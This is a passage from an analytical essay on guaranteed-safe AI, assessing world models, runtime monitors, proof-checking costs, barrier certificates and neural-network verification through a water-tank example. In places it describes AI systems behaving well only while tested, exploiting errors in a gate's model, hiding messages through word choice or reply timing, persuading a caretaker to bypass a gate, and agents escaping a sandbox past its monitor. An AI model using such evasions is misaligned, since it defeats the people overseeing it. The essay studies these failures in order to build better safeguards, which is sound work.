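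Dickson illustrates the gap between software and physical processes with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs would not cause the lander's onboard software to fail, but they had no proof that a transistor wouldn't fail or that the craft would reach the ground intact. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions.

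He also asks how anyone can know that "the machine described by the proof is this machine". Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system if people can also trust the hardware. Such a certificate would show which program a controller runs, but not which tank the plumber connected it to.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular testing tool for Python, objects to proofs that treat a neural network's numbers as real numbers. He calls their conclusions "completely irrelevant" because they ignore floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. For example, a counter in the common 32-bit format that goes up by 1 each time gets stuck at 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number and rounds it back down.

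Ammann replies that the claims in guaranteed-safe AI are only about the world model and what the system does in it, not about the inside of large neural networks. That answers most of the objection, but rounding still matters in any program that calculates the numbers in a certificate. The rounding rules are published, so engineers can put them in the model.

His other point, that reality is "also partially unknown", is harder to answer. To prove that a DNA sequence is safe for people, you would have to know how the human body responds to it, and by his rough estimate 40% of human RNA is unknown. Engineers can allow for an uncertain amount of rain because they know that it rains, but they can't estimate the effect of a mechanism that nobody has discovered. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that a world model hasn't solved the problem but has just "moved it around a bit", and he would rather people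 list specific threats and argue about each one.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model, so if the danger is real, a good model is possible. This doesn't follow, because the system needs to predict only what happens under the plan it chooses, while the gate's model has to cover every plan it could choose.

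Their better reply is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Moving the problem from the AI system to its surroundings can also help if the surroundings are easier to test. Tests of an AI system are unreliable partly because the system may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over, whereas rain falls the same way whether or not anyone measures it. If 3,000 days of records contain no day with more than 2 litres, the owners can say with 95% confidence that the chance of such a day is below one in a thousand, provided that the days are independent and the climate stays the same. This is ordinary statistical evidence, with the usual weaknesses. Its advantage over tests of the AI system shrinks when the surroundings contain people with something to gain, or when the agent can change the surroundings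 itself.

### Overestimating on purpose

Ammann accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that a sound overapproximation is enough. For example, if a tank never receives more than 2 litres of rain, an upper limit of 5 litres is sound, even though it badly overstates the rain.

The same approach deals with part of Dickson's worry about initial conditions, because the gate doesn't need the exact level of the tank. If the gauge reads 90 litres but may be wrong by 1 litre either way, the gate can treat the tank as holding 91 litres and allow at most 7 litres instead of 8.

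For quantities whose odds are unknown, Ammann would use imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions, as in the earlier calculation of scores for the tank. This lets a modeller express ignorance, but the set must still contain the distribution that the rain actually follows. If every distribution in the set stops at 2 litres, the model still excludes a 5-litre storm.

Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious option for showing that a model leaves nothing out is to prove that it is a sound abstraction of physical law. The specification would also forbid the AI from taking the system outside the conditions in which physicists know their theories to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to need an immense amount of computation, which they hope to reduce by building large models out of smaller ones. For the tank, physics would rule out water appearing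 from nowhere but would not limit how much rain falls.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro points out that engineers design systems and do not just take them as they find them. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep a chip's behaviour simple enough to predict. I think this is the best answer to the critics, since it is often easier to change the world to fit the model than to change the model to fit the world. But this approach works only for the parts of the world that somebody can build or enclose.

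A model can also predict well without being sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. A robot that loses one point in ten because of that error can still win the match, but a gate that lets through one overflow in ten is inadequate.

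Developers of learned world models mostly aim for good prediction too. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, writes that such models often leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints. She adds that predicting what is likely to happen differs from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose a human operator only ever filled the tank on dry days. A model trained on the operator's records would predict very little rain after a filling, so it would approve a large one even when the agent fills the tank in a storm, which the operator never did.

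### What a wide margin costs

A model with wide margins is easier to get right, but a gate that uses it blocks more actions. The table shows the effect of wider limits on the tank's gate when the tank starts at 90 litres.

| Largest disturbance in the model | Largest addition the gate allows |
|---|---|
| 2 litres | 8 litres |
| 5 litres | 5 litres |
| 10 litres | 0 litres |
| 12 litres | No certificate exists, even for adding nothing |

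If the building needs 6 litres a day, the 5-litre limit keeps the floor dry but leaves the building short of water. With a limit of 12 litres, the gate can't certify any choice, and the rain continues even if the agent does nothing. At the extreme, a model in which the water level could become anything is sound for every tank but useless.

Logicians call such a result vacuous. In his comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds says it is "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can avoid such results. His judgment is too harsh for a tank with a lid, and probably for much of the engineering Ammann has in mind. She limits the approach to well-understood fields, and cites passenger aviation and railways as ones where it already works or soon could.

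Her plan to clear viruses as safe by checking pairs of viral and human proteins is less convincing. It is sound only if the pairings cover every way a virus can enter a cell and the calculation never misses a pairing that works. If a biologist discovers another way in, the first condition fails, and the case is equivalent to the 5-litre storm.

Uncertainty also grows with time. If nobody measures the level between steps, five steps can bring 10 litres of rain, and the agent can't safely add anything. Ammann would therefore verify only a short stretch at a time. In one design she describes, the gate checks only whether, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a condition from which the backup controller could still rescue it. If the tank has a drain that removes 3 litres per step, the backup controller can cope with 2 litres of rain per step indefinitely, but not with 5. The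 proof that the rescue works therefore assumes the same limit on rainfall as the proof that it won't be needed.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for the model's errors in the guarantee itself. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that is provably safe in the model is then safe in the real world with probability of at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this comes to 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. ε has to come from outside the proof, and it may change. An agent that searches widely for actions the gate will approve can end up favouring those the model gets wrong, since some of the best-looking options look good only because of the model's mistake. A more capable agent may search more widely, in which case the engineers would have to estimate ε again for each new agent.

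### Models that contain people

Many useful tasks involve people, so the world model must include them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an AGI. They propose listing the actions each person might take, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for every combination. They would also let one system combine strict models of its machinery with looser models of its social surroundings.

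The difficulty is again how much unexpected behaviour the model should allow for. If it assumes that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car can be proved safe only if it passes a busy pavement at a crawl. Ruling out sudden steps lets the car go faster, but the proof then doesn't cover a pedestrian who takes one.

Conversation is even harder to model soundly. Ammann wants the approach to cover AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to because they could learn to exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post asked her to "sketch out how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology". A model that included every possible human response to a message would be sound, but a gate based on it would reject every message.

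Another commenter attempted an answer using a proposal from the post itself, where Ammann suggested that the gate could require a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information, so it couldn't hide a message in its choice of words. For the overapproximation, the commenter proposed assuming that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits and limiting how many times each person may use the AI. The commenter saw several problems with this, including that the AI could send extra information through the time it takes to reply and that nobody knows a good value for N.

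This is a clever way to limit the channel, but it provides almost no information about the people at the end of it. It also excludes most of what people want from an AI system, because a request such as improving a letter has no unique answer, unlike a request to factorise a number. The person who issued the challenge asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, and I suspect it is small.

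Ammann conceded that the approach fits badly with chatbots, and also with problems that depend on what individual people do unless something like the law of large numbers smooths out their actions. A grid operator can predict the total demand of a million households much better than the demand of one. But that prediction relies on an assumption about the world, that households decide more or less independently, which fails when many of them switch on their kettles during the same football match.

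The concession also matters for gates on machinery, because an agent that can't get a certificate for 9 litres may still be able to persuade the caretaker to open the valve by hand.

### What monitoring can catch in time

Researchers who verify controllers for cars and aircraft have long faced the same gap between model and world. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that a safety proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. Its remedy is ModelPlex, a method that derives a monitor from a verified model and proves that the monitor checks the right conditions. The monitor sits between the controller and the machinery and can switch to a safe fallback.

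*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) works out what such a monitor can guarantee. Bad commands are the easy case. If the agent requests 9 litres, the monitor can substitute the backup controller's command before the valve opens, so the request never affects the tank.

Errors in the model can be detected only by measurement, after the water has moved. Suppose the tank starts at 90 litres, the agent adds 4, and the gauge then reads 97. The extra 3 litres are more than the model allows, so the backup controller takes over with 3 litres of room left. Had the agent added 8 litres, as in the earlier example, the warning would have come too late. In a physical system, as Mitsch and Platzer put it, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". Monitoring therefore works well when a model fails mildly before it fails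 badly, but with a synthetic virus, the first evidence that the model is wrong may be an infected patient.

A monitor has to detect danger early enough to prevent an accident. A self-driving car might be required to stay at least a foot from other cars. By the time the gap is down to a foot, a crash may be unavoidable, so the monitor must check that the car still has room to stop at its current speed.

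Imperfect sensors make errors that build up slowly hard to detect. Suppose each reading of the tank is within half a litre of the truth. After an addition of u litres, the model allows the true level to rise by up to u + 2, but the reading may rise by up to u + 3, because the gauge could be half a litre low the first time and half a litre high the second. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings has to accept a rise of u + 3, so it might never detect 3 litres of rain at every step, although the model is wrong each time. Mitsch and Platzer show that the undetected error can keep growing with each step. Their improved monitor carries forward a range of possible true values from all the earlier readings, and would detect the extra rain in the tank by the third step.

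These proofs assume that each sensor stays within its stated error. If the gauge sticks at 90 while the agent adds nothing, the readings look the same as in a dry spell, and the tank can fill without any alarm.

A monitor can also check only quantities that appear in the model and that some sensor measures. The tank's model does not include the weight the floor can carry, so readings of the water level can agree with the model until the floor gives way. Similarly, seL4's formal model had no clock, so no comparison with it could have revealed a timing leak.

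## The cost of checking a safety certificate

Even if the world model is right, a gate must check a certificate before relying on it. "Checking that the agent is safe" can mean any of three tasks, which take very different amounts of work, so it can be harder than theorem provers make it look.

| Task | Example on the tank | What the checker has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Check a finished proof | Confirm the written calculation for 8 litres | Each step of the proof |
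| Check one action in one known state | Decide whether 8 litres may go into a tank that holds 90 | Every disturbance the model allows in the next step |
| Check a policy in every reachable state | Decide whether this controller can ever make the tank overflow | Every state the controller might get into, after any number of steps |

The 300-line Metamath verifier that Tegmark and Omohundro cite as an example does only the first task. If an agent is to run for years, somebody also has to do the third, and the resulting proof can be far longer than any a mathematician would write.

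### Short proofs and a proof of 200 terabytes

If each step of a proof lists its rule and the earlier lines it uses, the checker does a small amount of work per step, and a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Some proof formats save space by leaving out the reasons for a step, and checking then takes longer because the checker has to work them out. In Lean or Rocq, a single step may also depend on two expressions computing to the same value. The kernel has to run the computation to confirm this, so a one-line proof can take hours to check.

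Some proofs are also enormous. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. To prove the impossibility, they split the problem into a million pieces and had a solver rule out every colouring, which took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof came to almost 200 terabytes. They compressed it into a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the full proof, and other researchers later confirmed the result with a checker extracted from a Rocq formalisation.

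Every step of that proof is trivial to check, but checking all of it takes a lot of work because there are so many steps. Nobody knows a general argument that would avoid going through the cases. A safety proof that works through cases can grow in the same way.

### What a single witness can settle

A mathematician can show that a statement is provable with one proof, which the kernel can check, but a claim that a program is safe covers everything the program could ever do. Kang and Kim use the logical notation Σ₁ for the first kind of claim, that some object passes a finite check, and Π₁ for the second, that every object does.

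```
Provable (Σ₁):   there is a p such that p is a proof of S
Safe (Π₁):       for every input x and number of steps s,
                 the program has caused no violation by step s
```

Checking one proof is enough to establish that a statement is a theorem. But no number of passed tests can establish that an AI agent is safe on every input, because the next input may produce a violation, and a single violation refutes the claim.

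One example compares the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 with the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a program tested them. A working exploit is a witness that a system can be breached, just as a proof is a witness that a theorem holds. The defenders needed to establish that no exploit existed, a claim with no such witness. OpenAI had tested and validated the July sandbox, but the agents found a chain of faults that the tests had missed. A mathematician who fails to find a proof loses some computing time, while a defender who fails to find an exploit goes on using a system that may still have one.

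Kang and Kim prove that any program, however clever, that searches for violations and gives up after some computable number of tries will clear infinitely many unsafe programs. If it wrongly cleared only finitely many, the search combined with a table of those programs would correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. That would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it.

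Putting a monitor around the program instead of examining the program doesn't help either, because the monitor works only if every way out passes through it, and that is again a claim about every path. In July the agents got out through the service that supplied their software packages, a path that did not pass through the monitor.

A gate is still possible despite these results, because a proof that one particular program is safe is finite and a kernel can check it. According to Kang and Kim, such a proof usually rests on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. The gate can refuse any program that arrives without a proof, so it never has to determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. As a result, it also refuses safe programs whose safety its theory cannot prove. Kang and Kim therefore advise engineers to design a system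 together with its proof instead of building it first and hoping to find a proof later.

### Programs that carried their own proofs

By 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University had built a gate of this kind to let an operating system run code from strangers in its most privileged part. They worked with packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs. Filters run fast there, but a faulty or malicious one could overwrite anything in memory.

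In their design, the operating system publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. The operating system turns the filter's machine code into a logical formula that holds only if the code obeys the policy. If an instruction reads byte i of the packet, for example, the formula requires i to be smaller than the packet's length, and the attached proof can rely on an earlier instruction that tests this. If someone alters the code after the proof is written, the formula changes too, so either the old proof no longer fits or the altered code is still safe.

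Checking the proofs took between 1 and 3 milliseconds per filter. The operating system checked each proof once, and the filters then ran without further checks, faster than filters under the usual protections of the time. Proof size was more of a problem in later work on larger programs. In 2001 Necula and S. P. Rahul replaced the proofs for compiled Java programs with a stream of hints about which rule the checker should try next. The hints averaged 12% of the size of the code, about a thirtieth of the size of earlier proofs.

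The checker was less successful at first because the part that writes the formula also has to be trusted. Andrew Appel and colleagues at Princeton later reduced all the trusted parts, including the definition of safety, to fewer than 2,700 lines, which they said was a tenth the size of other such systems.

Proof-carrying code resembles a theorem prover more closely than any other gate on untrusted behaviour in this account. Checking a packet filter takes little computation because the policy doesn't cover whether the filter selects the right packets, and because a filter that only jumps forwards has no loops, so the checker can follow the code from beginning to end. For a program with loops, such as a controller that runs a tank or a power grid in one endless loop, the author must also supply an invariant for each loop.

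### Barrier certificates

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the barrier certificate in 2004 as an invariant for physical systems. The certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions.

```
1.  B ≤ 0 in every state where the system can start.
2.  B > 0 in every unsafe state.
3.  If B ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 after the next step.
```

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, so it never becomes unsafe. For a system that changes continuously, with state x and rate of change f(x), a common version of the third condition is ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 for every x, which means B cannot increase along any path.

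The tank needs such a function if its valve closes slowly. Suppose there is no rain, and that after the controller starts to close the valve, the flow drops by 1 litre per step. A tank at 95 litres with 4 litres flowing in is still below its limit of 100, but another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 litres will arrive before the valve is shut. Looking at the level alone misses this. With x for the level and v for the flow, a barrier that works is

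> B(x, v) = x + v(v + 1)/2 − 100

The middle term adds up all the water still to come. A tank that starts at 90 litres with a flow of 4 has B = 0, so it meets the first condition. The second holds because the middle term is never negative. For the third, the next level is x + v and the next flow is v − 1, and a line of algebra shows that B stays exactly the same:

> (x + v) + (v − 1)v/2 − 100 = x + v(v + 1)/2 − 100

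When the flow is zero, nothing changes, so B stays the same. This short argument covers every level, every flow and any number of steps. Checking the formula takes a minute, although someone had to think of it first.

### Three ways to check every state

A grid operator's equations will seldom cancel so neatly. When they don't, the checker needs a mechanical method to confirm that a condition holds at every state, and the usual methods all become computationally demanding, for different reasons.

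If B and the equations of motion are polynomials, each condition says that some polynomial is never negative. One way to show this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y², and a checker only has to multiply this out. In general, an untrusted solver looks for a symmetric matrix Q such that

> p(x) = zᵀ Q z

where p has degree 2d and z lists every product of the variables up to degree d. If Q is positive semidefinite, which means that zᵀQz is never negative for any z, then neither is p. With n variables, the side of the matrix is the binomial coefficient of n + d over d.

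| Variables | Side of the matrix at degree 4 | Side of the matrix at degree 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 |

The standard test for a positive semidefinite matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its side. Going from 10 variables to 100 at degree 6 therefore multiplies the work by more than 200 million. The work still grows more slowly than with the other two methods. However, some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a valid barrier may fail the test. Solvers also return rounded numbers, which the checker must repair or allow for to establish an exact result.

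Interval methods work for almost any formula. They bound its value over a whole box of states at once, always rounding outwards. For x − x² with x between 0 and 1, a simple interval calculation treats the two terms as unrelated and concludes that the value is at most 1 − 0 = 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Cutting the range in half improves the bound to 0.75, and further cuts tighten it more. But cutting each of ten variables into ten slices produces 10¹⁰ boxes to check.

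The third method divides the state space into a grid and checks every point. Ten tanks joined by pipes, with 100 possible levels each, have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need more than 3,000 years. Without the pipes, it would need only ten separate checks of 100 states each. If the levels vary continuously, the checker also needs a limit on how much can change between neighbouring grid points.

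Kang and Kim make the same point about computers. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could check them all. But a memory of 67 bits, a little over eight bytes, has more possible states than the ten tanks.

### Hard cases for any method

Better algorithms help with many systems, but they cannot remove the worst cases. A hybrid system mixes continuous change with sudden switches, like a tank whose water level rises or falls when a valve opens or shuts. If the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed, a program can always determine whether the system can reach an unsafe state. In the 1990s Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the question undecidable. Such a system can store a computer's memory in its clock readings, so determining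 whether it reaches a given state amounts to determining whether a program halts.

This limits certificates as well as algorithms, because whatever the format, some safe systems have no certificate. If every safe system of this kind had a certificate that some fixed checker accepts, an algorithm could search for a certificate and for a path to an unsafe state at the same time. One search would always succeed, so the algorithm would decide a question that no algorithm can decide.

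Neural networks raise a milder version of the problem. Many are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are "on", meaning they pass their input through, the network is a linear function that standard methods can check quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input violates a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it, but every known method for ruling out violations takes exponential time in the worst case.

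Most computer scientists believe that the complexity classes NP and co-NP are different. If they are right, some true safety claims about ReLU networks have no short proof in any format. A certificate for such a network would resemble the proof about Pythagorean triples, in that each step would be easy to check but there would be far too many steps.

### Neural-network verification in 2026

Worst cases may be rare in practice, and an annual contest gives a good idea of what current tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. For each problem, a tool had a limited time to prove that a network has a given property or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 violations, leaving 209 problems unsolved.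 It computes upper and lower bounds for each layer of a network in turn. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, for instance by treating a unit as on in one half and off in the other, and tries again.

| Problem set | What a tool has to settle | Size of the networks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Whether networks that steer aircraft away from collisions give the right kind of advice | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
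| cersyve | Whether a neural safety certificate is valid in every state of a bounded region | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Whether small changes to one picture leave its label the same | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 3,072 inputs | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | The same, for networks whose developers trained them to be easy to verify | Convolutional networks of seven layers | 38 of 60 |

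The ACAS Xu row shows progress. The original runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled every problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The last row looks worse than it should because the organisers deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in earlier runs of 1,000 seconds.

The contest also includes much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but most tasks for large networks cover only inputs close to a single image. To check a safety certificate, the tool has to cover the whole region in which the system operates, and the contest's networks for that task have a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs. A grid with hundreds of generators is far beyond that scale.

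### Whether neural certificates keep the checker small

In the 2026 programme thesis for ARIA, Ammann proposes neural certificates for systems where nobody could write the barrier function B by hand. Instead, a neural network learns to act as B. Ammann expects that checking such a certificate will take far less work than finding it, so that AI does the searching and the trusted checker stays small.

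Computing B for one state takes a single run of the network. Checking that B is a valid certificate means proving the three conditions for all states, and for a ReLU network this again means solving the NP-complete problem. The cersyve problems, for example, combine the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, which a general verification tool then checks. The effort is worthwhile, because 6 of the 12 certificates turned out to be invalid.

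The tools that do this work are very different from a small trusted kernel. The leading ones run on graphics processors, and several depend on a commercial optimisation program called Gurobi. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The counts for those eight ranged from 1, for the winner, to 955, for a tool whose developer partly blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The worse error for a gate is a false "proved", which would let a bad certificate through, whereas a false alarm would only make it refuse a good one. SobolBox, one of the tools, can report "proved" after only a thorough search for violations, as its author states.

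Kang and Kim's asymmetry appears in the contest's rules. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, so the organisers can run the network on that input and check, but a tool that reports "proved" supplies no evidence. The organisers can catch a mistaken "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample or if they built the problem with a known answer. One set of problems contains hidden violations, and another translates logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. So the people who build verifiers have to judge them by testing. Ladner and colleagues call requiring tools to produce proofs a "longer term goal".

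Hatfield-Dodds accused such proofs of ignoring rounding, which also causes trouble in the contest because two machines may round the same calculation differently. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. This compromise is sensible for a contest, but a proof checker never needs one.

If verification tools wrote out their splits and bounds as a proof, a small program could replay it, and nobody would need to trust the tools themselves. The ARIA thesis allows for this, since it lists the proof formats of automatic solvers among its certificates. Its claim about a small checker is a hope at present, but such proofs could make it true. The checker would still have to read the whole proof, so it could take a long time to run despite being small.

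### Settling for a probability

A gate can require less than certainty. Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas extended barrier certificates to systems with random disturbances, using a function V that satisfies slightly different conditions.

```
1.  V ≥ 0 in every state.
2.  V ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
3.  The average of V after the next step is no greater than V now.
```

The value of V in the starting state is then an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. On average, V cannot grow, like the money of a gambler who plays fair or unfavourable games. If the system became unsafe with probability p, that average would reach at least p, so p cannot exceed the starting value.

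Suppose a tank gains 1 litre with probability 1/3 and loses 1 litre with probability 2/3 at each step. The process stops if the tank is empty, and the tank overflows on reaching 101 litres. The function V(x) = 2^(x − 101) equals 1 at 101 litres, and its average after a step equals its current value, because (1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V. A tank that starts at 90 litres therefore overflows with probability at most 2⁻¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. This certificate allows a small probability of overflow, but the checker still has to confirm the third condition in every state, and it now also has to compute averages.

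Testing avoids the work of checking a certificate. If the true chance of failure per trial is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Being 95% confident that p is below one in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept less evidence in an example about self-driving cars, where they say that a car which completes a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over the distance, so the record falls well short of 95% confidence.

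They also describe a way to reduce the number of tests. If two detectors fail independently and each misses at most one hazard in a thousand, both will miss the same hazard at most once in a million. Showing this would take about 3,000 trials of each detector without a miss, instead of three million trials of the pair. As with Lean's separate checkers, the estimate fails if an agent searches for inputs that fool both.

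A statistical bound also applies only to the situations from which the trials were drawn, so it gives little assurance about an input that a capable agent would choose on purpose. NNV, another tool in the contest, has a statistical mode that handles larger networks than its exact methods can, but its developers note that this mode gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Ways to make checking cheaper

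Advocates have good replies to much of this. One is that a gate seldom needs to check all 10²⁰ states of the ten tanks, because the system's state is roughly known. If gauge readings and the weather narrow each tank to five possible levels, the gate has to check 5¹⁰ states, or just under 10 million, which takes a hundredth of a second at a billion per second. As in Ammann's short-horizon design, however, the gate must also establish that the backup controller could still rescue the system from wherever it ends up, and that claim is again about all states.

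Engineers can prove that claim once, before they switch the agent on. With a valid barrier for the backup controller, the gate only has to calculate B for each state the proposed action might lead to. In the slow-valve example, it accepts an action if x + v(v + 1)/2 is at most 100 afterwards. The barrier doesn't depend on who proposed the action, so the owners can replace the agent with a cleverer one and keep the certificate. This is the best answer to the worry about how much work checking takes, because the difficult proof remains valid until someone changes the tank, the backup controller or the model.

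Ammann notes that the effort of verification has historically scaled poorly with the size of a system, and expects AI tools to change that. Language models do make proofs much easier to find, but a checker still has to verify them, and it has more work to do when a model produces longer proofs more quickly. The ARIA thesis therefore also plans for checkers that work in parallel and don't recheck old results when someone adds a new one.

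AI could help more by finding shorter proofs. The formula v(v + 1)/2 replaces a table of every level and flow, and the worst-case results don't rule out that many real systems have an equally compact barrier that nobody has noticed. AI can also improve the tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 contest, where it settled 3,108 problems and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. Unless Vibecheck also produced proofs, though, a gate that used it would have to trust a large program written by an AI, where a prover trusts only a small kernel.

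Faster tools help less than one might expect when the work grows exponentially. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the α,β-CROWN team cut its running time on one kind of neural certificate by more than half. If each additional variable doubles the work, that improvement lets the tool handle one more variable in the same time.

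Developers can also make a network easier to check by training it so that simple bounds on its behaviour are tight, but this makes the network perform worse. In the Challenging Certified Training set, the better of two networks built to withstand larger changes to a picture labels only 58% of ordinary pictures correctly. For 35% of pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's label stays correct despite such changes.

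## Proposals that have effects before, during and after the check

A theorem prover can reject a proof, spend a week checking one or go a year without one, without harming anyone. With an agent that acts in the world, rejection, delay and the lack of a proposal can each cause harm. The agent may change things while it works out what to propose, things may change while the gate checks the proposal, and events continue after a refusal.

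### Acting in order to propose

An agent often has to act to find out what it can safely propose. Suppose nobody knows how fast water flows through the tank's inlet. The agent can find out by opening the valve for a second, but if the tank is nearly full, that test could make it overflow. The gate therefore has to check the test too, before anyone knows the flow rate.

Even reading a web page can have effects, because the agent can put data into the address it requests, and the site's owner sees that address. A gate that checks only write operations would miss this.

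The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is an extreme case. According to Kang and Kim, the agents tested each candidate exploit by running it against the target, so even a failed test affected someone's system, and a successful test was itself the breach.

Retrying can also do harm. Some websites ask for a one-time code before a countdown ends, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Atomicity for Agents* that an agent that keeps trying after the code expires may lock itself out repeatedly.

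If people read the proposals, a refused one can still influence them. For example, the caretaker might read a note in a refused proposal saying that the building will run out of water by noon, and then open the valve by hand. Taken literally, the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues requires the world model to include the effect of this note. It is easier to ban notes, accept only a number and a formal certificate, and delete refused proposals unread than to model that effect. But the owners then lose a way to find out why the gate keeps refusing. If a person has the final say, that person also has to read something to make the decision.

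### When the state moves during the check

A certificate for adding 8 litres applies to a tank that contains 90 litres. If the gate takes three steps to check it and 2 litres of rain fall into the tank during each step, the tank contains 96 litres when the valve opens. The largest safe addition has by then fallen from 8 litres to 2, but the agent still adds 8 and brings the tank to 104.

The gate can plan for this by assuming the worst rain during its check. If the check takes d steps, the limit becomes 8 − 2d litres. This is safe, but a slower check reduces what the agent may add, even on a dry day. A three-step check lowers the limit by 6 litres, and with a five-step check the gate can't certify even adding nothing.

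Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name. If an attacker swaps in a different file under the same name between the two steps, the program opens the wrong file. Operating systems can prevent this by checking and opening in a single operation, or by keeping a reference to the file itself instead of its name.

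Web pages offer no such operation. A browser agent looks at a page and then spends seconds running a language model, while the page goes on loading. On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues saw an advertisement appear over the spot where a reader would click to continue. Prices cause a subtler failure. An agent decides to buy something because it costs less than the user's limit, the price then rises, and the button that confirms the purchase stays where it was. Their definition covers both cases. Write s for the page when the agent looked and s′ for the page when it acts:

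> The agent is vulnerable if s′ differs from s, and its action refers to a different element or value in s′ than in s.

In tests of ten open-source browser agents, vulnerability to page changes between planning and action was widespread. The proposed remedy records changes to the page while the agent plans and checks the record just before the agent acts. If something relevant has changed, the agent stops and tells the user. This shortens the dangerous period from seconds to the order of a hundred milliseconds, but the page can still change in that time.

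*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes fusing the check and the action into one tool call, so that the agent's language model doesn't deliberate between them. GPT-4o decides in advance which pairs of tools to fuse, so any pair it overlooks stays unprotected. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that fusing, combined with two other measures, reduced flaws arising between check and action from 12% to 8% of runs on a 66-task benchmark. That is useful for an ordinary assistant but falls far short of what the word "gate" suggests.

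Fusing works completely only if whoever controls the state cooperates. When a customer places a limit order for shares at no more than $50, the stock exchange compares the price with the limit at the moment of the trade. Nobody controls the rain, but the tank's owners can do the slow part of the check earlier. They prove once that adding u litres is safe whenever the level is at most 98 − u. The gate then only has to compare a fresh gauge reading with 98 − u just before it opens the valve.

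### What happens after a refusal

If a gate blocks a steering command, the car keeps moving in whatever direction its wheels point, so refusing the command is also a choice about what happens next.

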